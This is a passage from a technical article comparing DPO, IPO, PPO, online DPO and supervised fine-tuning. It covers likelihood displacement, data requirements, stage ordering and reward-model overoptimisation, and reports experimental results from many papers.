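Here $g_\theta$ is the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, which is DPO's margin divided by $\beta$. The gap now has a target, $1/(2\beta)$, and overshooting it raises the loss as much as falling short by the same amount. The table shows the probability of the letter at each method's optimum.

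| Labels favouring the letter | DPO, β = 0.5 | IPO, β = 0.5 | DPO, β = 5 | IPO, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.973 | 0.868 | 0.833 | 0.808 |
| 100% | tends to 1 | 0.916 | tends to 1 | 0.816 |

The same $\beta$ restrains the policy more in IPO than in DPO, because IPO weighs the penalty against a win rate instead of an unbounded reward. The important difference is in the bottom row, where $\beta$ still controls IPO's result.

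Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on toy problems with a few possible actions. When the data contained one comparison for each pair of three actions, and one action won both of its comparisons, DPO converged to always choosing that action at every $\beta$ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when $\beta$ was large. They did not train a language model, and DPO runs on language models usually stop long before any probability reaches zero.

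### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models with up to 6 billion parameters.

The first task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward and generated the preference pairs, so the researchers could measure exactly how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence. Across 22 training runs, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that had access to the true reward, which suggests that the optimisation, and not only the reward model, limited PPO.

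The second task, summarising Reddit posts, used the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones and preferred DPO's about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (a setting for how random the output is). At high temperatures, PPO's win rate fell to the level of the untuned model, while DPO's was much steadier. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, the win rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

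In a direct comparison of the two models' Reddit summaries, people preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked only which was better, and 54% when also asked which was more concise. The comparison therefore favoured DPO only slightly, and people agreed with one another on just 65% of the pairs.

The third task was single-turn dialogue, which lacked a real comparison with PPO because Rafailov and colleagues could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform the untuned base model. As a stand-in, they generated 128 responses from a supervised model and kept the one a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this computationally intensive procedure or better. These results established that a much simpler method could compete with PPO on small models, but they depended on how well the PPO baselines had been tuned.

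### Why a preferred response can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it does not directly constrain either response's probability. The cover-letter example had only two responses, so if the probability of one fell, the other's had to rise. A real model can move probability to other responses, so both can fall.

Suppose the reference model gives the letter 40%, the question 10% and everything else 50%. These two policies have the same DPO loss, because in both the letter is 40 times as likely as the question:

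| Policy | Letter | Question | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| First trained policy | 48% | 1.2% | 50.8% |
| Second trained policy | 20% | 0.5% | 79.5% |

The second policy writes the preferred response half as often as before. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore concludes that predicting preferences correctly does not show that a model's own responses have improved.

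This happens often in practice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and they reproduced it in a very simple setting. They asked a model whether it agreed with a statement, then trained it with DPO on that prompt alone to prefer one single-word answer to another. The preferred answer's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every run. The table gives some of the averages over ten prompts, at the point of the largest fall.

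| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Notable answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

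The change in the first row is harmless because the answer still expresses agreement. In the other rows, some of the probability went to answers with the opposite meaning. This happens because the model picks a token by comparing its internal state with a stored vector for each token, and the update moves that state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Whatever the two words have in common, including their negative meaning, cancels in the subtraction, and the remaining direction can be closer to "Yes" than to "No".

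For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes at each token. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the preferred and rejected responses, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle h_w, h_l\rangle - \lVert h_w\rVert^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. The researchers sorted a public preference dataset by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell, though in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict the effect.

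Displacement can partly undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, then used DPO to train it to prefer refusals. The model already refused most of the time, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After training, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts, and fell similarly on new ones. Lowering the probability of one refusal had also lowered the probability of similar refusals, and some of that probability shifted to harmful answers.

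*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews another explanation besides similar pairs, based on KL divergence. If we sample responses from the reference model, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is never positive. Any change to the policy must therefore lower the average log-probability of the reference model's typical responses. The preferred responses' log-probability is bound to fall only if they are also typical of the reference model. That is roughly true when developers have first fine-tuned the reference model on them, as Rafailov and colleagues did for dialogue.

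The same review describes a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of a rejected response shifts most of the freed probability to whatever output was already most likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports this effect in a 410-million-parameter model, along with especially severe suppression of responses that were already unlikely.

Preferred responses that start to become less likely during training also tend to keep doing so. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three. GPT-4 picked the trained model's summaries over the original model's 51.8% of the time after one epoch, but only 45.0% after two and 34.7% after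 four.

Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Remove similar pairs.** In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity, using a version of their score adjusted for length. This prevented the drop in refusals.
- **Add a supervised term.** Adding $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ to the loss makes it costly for the preferred response to become less likely. It also prevented the drop, but filtering raised the refusal rate further.
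- **Change the penalty.** Pipano and colleagues replaced the KL divergence. For a response whose probability is $t$ times its reference value, the KL term is proportional to $t\log t$, which is smallest when $t$ is about 0.37. They prove that this can favour a fall when the penalty effectively covers only responses in the dataset. Their substitute, $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, is smallest when $t$ is 1. In effect, $\beta$ doubles for a response whose probability has halved.

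With the new penalty, the probability kept falling for only 4.21% of the preferred responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, and the win rate was still 51.0% after four epochs. The win rate was never much above 50%, so the penalty prevented harm in this experiment but did not make the summaries noticeably better.

Displacement is often harmless. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved general instruction-following in many models, presumably because the probability usually moves to other acceptable responses. Displacement is more dangerous when a small change in meaning matters a lot, as with refusals.

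### What data DPO needs

DPO's pairs normally come from a fixed dataset, so their quality matters a great deal. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) emphasise coverage in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. If a good response never appears in the pairs, nothing in the loss directly makes it more likely. Its probability can still change because all responses share the model's parameters, but no comparison determines whether it rises or falls.

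Pan and colleagues also tested whether the preferred or the rejected response in each pair matters more. They used a reward model to sort responses into five quality levels, then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly released supervised model, on pairs drawn from different combinations of levels. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's responses with those of a strong baseline, with a correction for length. Before this training, the supervised model won 12.7% of the time.

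| Preferred response | Rejected response | Win rate after DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Improving the preferred response added over 10 points, while changing the rejected one made a difference of at most 3 points. In a further test with identical preferred responses, widening the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

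A result from Geng, Ivison and colleagues' *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) seems to contradict this. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs in which even the preferred response came from a weaker model. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses reduced its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, but DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

A simpler experiment shows why this is possible. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. When Geng and colleagues instead used DPO to train it to prefer three headings to two, the average rose to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Training it to prefer two headings to three reduced the average to 1.1, while training it on pairs in which both responses had three left the average nearly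 unchanged at 6.1. The model learned from the pairs whether to write more or fewer headings, but the pairs didn't indicate how many to stop at.

Geng and colleagues then applied this to the full Tülu 3 recipe, which uses responses from models with at least 70 billion parameters and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgements. They instead paired responses from a 3-billion-parameter model with responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and always labelled the larger model's response as preferred. The resulting model matched Tülu 3's average score on 11 benchmarks. They conclude that the preferred responses need only be about as good as those of the model being trained, and that beyond that point, the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses matters most.

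The two sets of results can probably both be right. Much of the gain in Pan and colleagues' experiment seems to have come from imitation, since supervised fine-tuning on the best responses alone reached a win rate of 35.8%, almost as high as DPO's 36.5%. Geng and colleagues removed that benefit by choosing responses that were not worth imitating, which left only the contrast. Pan and colleagues' own formula for the optimum also allows a model to surpass its data. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of preferred and rejected responses, and the two are drawn independently, the best policy is proportional to

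$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Setting $\beta$ to 0.1 raises the ratio to the tenth power, so a small difference between the two distributions can cause a large change in behaviour.

The source of the responses matters too. Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of their data with pairs whose rejected responses came from the model being trained. This raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor.

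Pairs of nearly equal quality are less useful to DPO than clear ones. Chen and colleagues had a translation model produce 32 translations of each sentence, then made clear pairs from the best and worst and tied pairs from the two closest in quality. Adding the tied pairs made DPO's translations worse but kept the policy nearer the reference model. The policy stayed nearer because, in the formula for the optimum, a true preference of 50% leaves the reference odds unchanged. When they changed the loss to give ties their own probability, they could include the tied pairs without losing quality.

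To build preference pairs for the LLM-jp-4 models, the developers sampled four responses to each prompt from the supervised model itself, scored them with a separate model, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). They dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model would not simply learn to prefer a certain length.

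### Other versions of the objective

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) catalogue many variants in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. Three common ones each change a different part of DPO.

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on individual responses labelled good or bad, instead of pairs. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that this makes data easier to collect. The loss applies a curve based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses.

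SimPO removes the reference model. Its implicit reward is $\beta$ times the response's average log-probability per token, and the loss trains the preferred response's reward to exceed the rejected one's by a set margin. Dividing by length keeps a long response from scoring lower just because it has more tokens. But without a reference model, the loss has no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

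Online DPO uses the same loss, but the current policy generates new response pairs during training, and a person or a judge model labels them. This requires the sampling that DPO was designed to avoid, but the comparisons now cover what the policy produces. Pan and colleagues show that if developers generate only the rejected responses this way and keep the preferred ones fixed, the method becomes nearly the same as supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

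Changing the loss may not help much overall. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a study from the same year that compared 20 variants with the original. None performed significantly better after a correction for the number of comparisons.

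## Do supervised fine-tuning, PPO and DPO produce different models?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model towards the mixture of responses that demonstrators wrote, while RLHF trains it towards a reweighted version of the reference model, so we should expect them to produce different models. DPO is supposed to have the same target as RLHF with a separate reward model. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that both methods reach this target if developers have unlimited comparisons, the reward model can represent people's true reward, and the policy can represent the true optimum. Real training rarely meets these conditions.

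### Models that can't represent the right answer

Shi and colleagues judge each method by the true reward minus the KL penalty, which both are meant to maximise. With unlimited data, the better method depends on which model is too limited:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | equal | DPO equal or better |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF equal or better | either can win |

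A poor reward model gives PPO the wrong scores to optimise, and DPO avoids this problem because it doesn't use a reward model. If the policy is the limitation instead, RLHF still learns the right reward and then finds the best policy available. DPO finds the policy that best fits the comparisons, which may be worse. Online DPO, which trains on newly generated pairs, does not always match RLHF in this case.

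A policy usually has more to learn than a reward model. The reward model reads a finished cover letter and gives it a score, but the policy must choose the first word, whose value depends on everything likely to follow. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by $\exp(q/\beta)$ and rescales. At the last token, $q$ is the reward. At every earlier token it is

$$q(y_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(q(s)/\beta)\big]$$

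where $s$ is the next token, drawn from the reference model. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model, after a certain opening, is equally likely to finish with a letter worth 2 or a letter worth 0. The opening then has a $q$ of log((e² + 1)/2), or 1.43. DPO has to learn such values for every partial response.

DPO can require more data than learning a reward model. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model's error can shrink in proportion to $k \log d / n$, while DPO's can shrink no faster than $d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the numerators are about 69 and 1,000, ignoring constants. However, the faster rate needs an estimator that takes a lot of computation. The guarantee for a less demanding estimator is too weak to prove an advantage at the sample sizes where DPO's limit applies.

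Their small experiments fit the theory. With GPT-2 Large and an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward, RLHF did better than online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, but worse when they restricted the reward model instead. Reward models also predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards when comparisons were scarce.

### When the optimum favours the less popular response

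Suppose the reference model writes the finished cover letter (response A) 10% of the time and asks the question (response B) the other 90%. Labellers prefer the letter by three to one, and $\beta$ is 1. The optimal odds of writing the letter are then 1/9 × 3, or one to three. The KL penalty outweighs the labellers' preference, so a model at the exact optimum writes the letter only 25% of the time.

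Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only if this never happens. Their condition is that, for every preference pair,

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

In the example, the left side is −2.20 and the right side is −1.10, so the condition fails, but DPO and RLHF still give the same result. The DPO loss, averaged over labels that split three to one, is lowest when the policy's odds are three times the reference odds, which again gives the letter 25%.

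The two optima differ if every recorded label favours the letter, because DPO then pushes the letter's probability towards 100%, while the optimum for the true reward stays at 25%. Unanimous labels cause the same kind of divergence even when the condition holds. With the earlier reference model, which wrote the letter 80% of the time, the true optimum at this $\beta$ is 92%, and DPO still pushes towards 100%. The condition therefore determines whether the optimum ranks the preferred response first, but not, by itself, whether the methods have different optima. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that DPO's algebra works whether or not the condition holds, and attribute the divergence to a loss that always falls as the preferred response gains probability.

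They also point out that a short training run may stop before the letter becomes the more likely response, because the push towards the letter weakens as training proceeds. In this example, the weight on a pair that favours the letter falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.1 by the time the two responses are equally likely. A policy that has gone from writing the letter 10% of the time to 30% has reduced its loss on such pairs, but it still usually asks the question.

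For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta$ at 0.1, Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs in a public dataset violated the condition. The condition uses probabilities of whole responses, and a longer response usually has a lower probability however good it is. The reference log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.7 nats, compared with an average reward correction of 0.2. A violation rate near one half is therefore weak evidence that the model had the wrong preferences.

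Their proposed repair, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a bonus to the RLHF objective for making preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. In the resulting loss, DPO's margin must first overcome an extra amount:

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the bonus. In the example, the bracket is 10 + 1.11, so a $\gamma$ of about 0.099 raises the letter's probability to 50%, and any larger value makes the letter more likely than not. Real responses have such small probabilities that the formula would give enormous margins, so it was presumably rescaled for the experiments, which set $\gamma$ to 0.25. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 would also work here, because the ordinary optimum would then write the letter more than 99.9% of the time.

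CPO won 26.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length, against 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, CPO scored 32.6% and DPO 28.9%. The gap was much larger when Yang and colleagues deliberately spoiled the reference model by first training it on rejected responses. DPO then scored between 15% and 17% on AlpacaEval 2, and CPO between 24% and 28%. It's less clear that CPO helps for the reason they give, because a simpler fix, which treated every negative reference log-ratio as zero, scored only 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO under the same judge. Most of CPO's advantage over that fix must come from some other effect of the larger margin.

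### Why training on the policy's own responses can help

DPO trains on a fixed set of response pairs, which resemble the policy's own responses less and less as training changes it. In online training, a reward model labels the policy's latest responses instead. It isn't obvious why this should help, because the reward model learned people's preferences from the same comparisons, and the new responses add no human judgements. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, cite the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing data can lose information about its source but never add any. They also prove that, with perfect optimisation, RLHF and direct training on the comparisons produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards.

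They then compared online and offline training on Reddit summaries, using the openly released Pythia models. Both versions started from the same supervised model, used the same human comparisons and trained with the DPO loss. In the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. The online models had a higher win rate with GPT-4o as the judge, and the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points as they varied the amount of preference data. Online training also improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO, without any new human labels.

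Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the gain. Extra training steps or a different kind of penalty could not account for it, since both versions used the same number of steps and the same kind of penalty. More prompts didn't seem to be the reason either, because nearly tripling the number used for online training barely changed the result. They also considered whether reward models make better use of varied data, but a round of online training still improved the DPO policy when all the compared summaries came from the supervised model.

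They did find that reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards did, even though both used the same starting model and data. They argue that this is because judging a summary is easier than writing one. If a fairly simple rule separates good summaries from bad ones, a network can learn that rule from fewer examples than it would need to learn to write good summaries. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while offline DPO searches among all policies. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

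This explanation predicts that the gain should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. The researchers tested it in two ways:

- They asked for two-word summaries, and online training added only about one percentage point.
- They replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written summary the model reproduces in order. To judge by this standard, a model needs to know the human summary, and a model that knew it could simply write it out. Online training added nothing, though a further pass of offline DPO helped slightly, so the score had not reached its ceiling.

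The second test is more convincing. The first result could simply reflect that there are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. Both tests used summarisation. Swamy and colleagues expect online training to have a larger advantage in conversations and agent tasks that need planning, but they did not test this.

He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, found a less consistent advantage. They describe a trade-off in which DPO uses real human labels for responses that the policy may no longer give, while RLHF uses the policy's current responses but relies on a reward model to predict which ones people would prefer.

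Their experiments used HH-RLHF, a set of 170,000 human comparisons of dialogue responses. As DPO moved further from the reference model, it kept getting better at predicting held-out human choices, but its win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell. With GRPO, reward and win rate rose together throughout the range they tested. Close to the reference model, however, DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO at the same KL divergence, so human labels helped more there than fresh responses.

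He and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with each method on HH-RLHF and on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated labels. GPT-5.2 compared the results with the supervised model's responses:

| Method | HH-RLHF, win rate (%) | UltraFeedback, length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| Online DPO | 81.7 | 69.3 |
| PPO | 80.9 | 72.8 |
| GRPO | 81.6 | 73.3 |
| Ultra-DPO | 87.8 | 77.9 |

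Offline DPO did slightly better than PPO on the first dataset and worse on the second. The difference on the first is small given that PPO's win rate had a standard deviation of 3 points across three runs. Online DPO did not beat offline DPO on that dataset, unlike in Swamy and colleagues' summaries. The value of online training probably depends on how accurately the reward model scores responses for the task.

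Ultra-DPO, the paper's own method, trains on both the human preference pairs and the policy's new responses. It needs no separate reward model, because DPO's implicit reward scores the new responses. The KL penalty is weaker for the new responses than for the human pairs. On HH-RLHF, Ultra-DPO trained on half of the human labels had a higher win rate than every other method trained on all of them. It has no extra source of human preferences, so it must be making better use of the ones it has.

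### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* that SFT can be written as a special case of reinforcement learning, in which the reward is $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the demonstrated response and zero for every other response. A demonstration that the model would write once in a hundred attempts therefore has a reward of 100, and one it would write half the time has a reward of 2. This lets SFT pull a model strongly towards unfamiliar text, while ordinary reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model already produces.

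This might make SFT more likely to damage other abilities. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tested generalisation with a card game in which the model must combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

| Model | Best point during SFT | End of SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
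| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

Success under the new rule peaked early in SFT and then fell, while success under the training rule kept rising. PPO recovered most of the loss, though success under the training rule fell somewhat, but it could not do so if SFT had gone on too long. Jin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly restored an ability the model once had. The evidence is weak, though. The paper is a draft with to-do notes still in the text, and its percentages are consistent with a test of 234 hands. If the test was that size, Qwen's whole decline and recovery amounts to six hands. On this test, stopping SFT at its best point would have done at least as well as adding PPO.

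Model merging, which combines the parameters of separately trained models, provides indirect evidence on forgetting. In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on five automatically checked tasks, including mathematics and coding, and merged the resulting models in pairs. With one common merging method, models trained with SFT lost an average of 19% of their original performance, and those trained with GRPO lost 7%. PPO showed a similar advantage over SFT on the tasks where they tried it.

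Smaller parameter changes are a likely reason. In mathematics, the size of the total change was 6.5 for SFT on the fixed dataset and 0.78 for reinforcement learning. For SFT on the model's own selected responses it was 2.36, so much of the difference came from the source of the responses, not the algorithm.

Merging shows how much training on one task interferes with training on another, which isn't quite the same as forgetting. Reinforcement learning also does not always preserve more than SFT. On the public benchmarks described earlier, InstructGPT scored lower after PPO without the pretraining updates than after SFT alone. InstructGPT's reward came from a model of labellers' preferences, while Ren and colleagues used automatic checks on narrow tasks.

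The SFT objective rewards preserving the full variety of the demonstrators' responses, while RLHF with a small $\beta$ nearly eliminates the less popular response. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 studies that link preference training to less variety in wording and ideas. Jiang and colleagues describe entropy bonuses, which reward varied output, as crucial for stopping reinforcement learning from collapsing onto a few responses. SFT can also narrow a model's output, and they describe a variant of SFT that adds an entropy term to counter this.

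### The stage at which values are set

Bhatia and colleagues traced how a model's answers to contested questions change during training. They saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models throughout post-training and asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each response as supporting, neutral or opposing. They use the term "values" to mean only a model's average stances, as measured this way.

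SFT changed the models' stances early and sometimes by a lot. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca moved it towards support. Neither dataset was designed to teach opinions, but the shifts match the stances in the data: 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

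Preference training on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF then changed the stances less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which slightly understates it, since support on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO in one set of runs. They attribute the limited effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected responses usually differed in style and length but expressed nearly the same values. The comparisons therefore contained little information about which values to adopt.

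One experiment used 9,453 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supporting response was always preferred, DPO raised the Llama model's support on immigration by 0.53, SimPO by 0.15 and PPO by 0.00. The same comparisons can therefore produce quite different models, depending on the training method. With the labels reversed, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition.

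Some of this difference comes from settings. PPO moved further when the researchers lowered $\beta$, so the experiment doesn't show that PPO can't change a model's stances. DPO moved further when they raised $\beta$, which is the opposite of what the formula for the optimum predicts and suggests that the DPO runs stopped well short of the optimum.

Google DeepMind found a similar pattern in much larger models. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), by its interpretability team, compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions made by applying only SFT to the pretrained models. The production models had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning, but the two versions of each model behaved very similarly on ethical dilemmas, refusals, harmful requests, cheating on a programming task and a sample of real user prompts. The researchers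 had not expected this, and they do not claim that it holds for other model families.

SFT data can also pass on traits from the models that helped to produce it, so a behaviour found after SFT did not necessarily originate in the SFT data alone. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, reports that filtering unwanted behaviour out of SFT data often works surprisingly poorly.

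### Which stages developers use

Recent recipes generally combine these methods. Jiang and colleagues found that application studies published between 2023 and 2025 increasingly used SFT and reinforcement learning together. Published accounts of individual models show some of the combinations:

| Model | Stages after pretraining | What the developers or researchers say about them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | SFT, then GRPO | GRPO brought the model closer to human preferences and raised benchmark scores |
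| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | SFT as a warm-up, then reinforcement learning | Jin and colleagues call this the standard pipeline for reasoning models, with much better results on complex reasoning than SFT alone |
| LLM-jp-4 (2026) | SFT, then DPO on pairs of the model's own responses | dropping pairs of very unequal length keeps the model from simply learning to prefer a certain length |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash (2026) | SFT, then other stages such as reinforcement learning | SFT is a high-leverage place to change safety-related behaviour |

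SFT comes first in all four. Jiang and colleagues note that without demonstrations, reinforcement learning often needs extensive exploration to find good responses. SFT makes such responses common enough to reinforce, but Jin and colleagues' results suggest that if SFT goes on too long, the later stage may be unable to repair the damage.

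## What happens when a learned reward is optimised too hard?

Preference training, like supervised fine-tuning, can go on too long. The measured reward keeps rising, but past some point the responses get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

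A reward model learns from comparisons of an earlier policy's responses, and its scores contain errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) separates several kinds of error, of which the mildest is random noise. Suppose the true quality of cover letters and the reward model's error vary independently, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A letter that scores 2 points above average then has an expected quality only 1 point above average, because selecting for high scores favours positive errors as much as quality. This noise shrinks the gain, but letters with higher scores are still better on average.

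Quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy changes. If longer letters in the comparisons were usually better, the reward model may learn that length is good, which is roughly right between 100 and 300 words but wrong at 2,000. No labeller saw a 2,000-word letter, so nothing in the data corrects the mistake. The supervised model would almost never write one, but training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including the responses that the reward model overrates most.

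### The 2022 scaling study

Tracking true quality throughout training would take an enormous number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised against each proxy with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

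With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each method and proxy. The constant $b$ controls the eventual decline, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to text unlike the proxy's training data. With invented values of 1 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$, the PPO formula gives:

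| KL divergence (nats) | Change in gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 |
| 7.4 | +1.36 (the peak) |
| 25 | +0.98 |
| 54.6 | 0 |
| 100 | −1.51 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the policy could diverge further before quality fell. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, the proxies did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons did not help. A larger policy gained less from training, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

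The study measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, so it can't show whether the gold model's scores differ from people's preferences, or whether labellers' choices differ from what users need.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how results depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supplied one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. With $M$ comparisons, the highest achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, and the KL divergence a developer allows should grow as $\log M$. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, therefore supports about twice the divergence.

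Optimising a learned reward resembles picking the best of many random draws. The best of $N$ draws from a bell curve is about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above average, and comparisons can identify the best only among the responses they cover. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted nearly as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, but growth in proportion to $M$ fitted badly. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses, but not PPO. Their budgets in nats don't carry over to PPO because it uses far more divergence for the same gain.

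### Overoptimisation without a reward model

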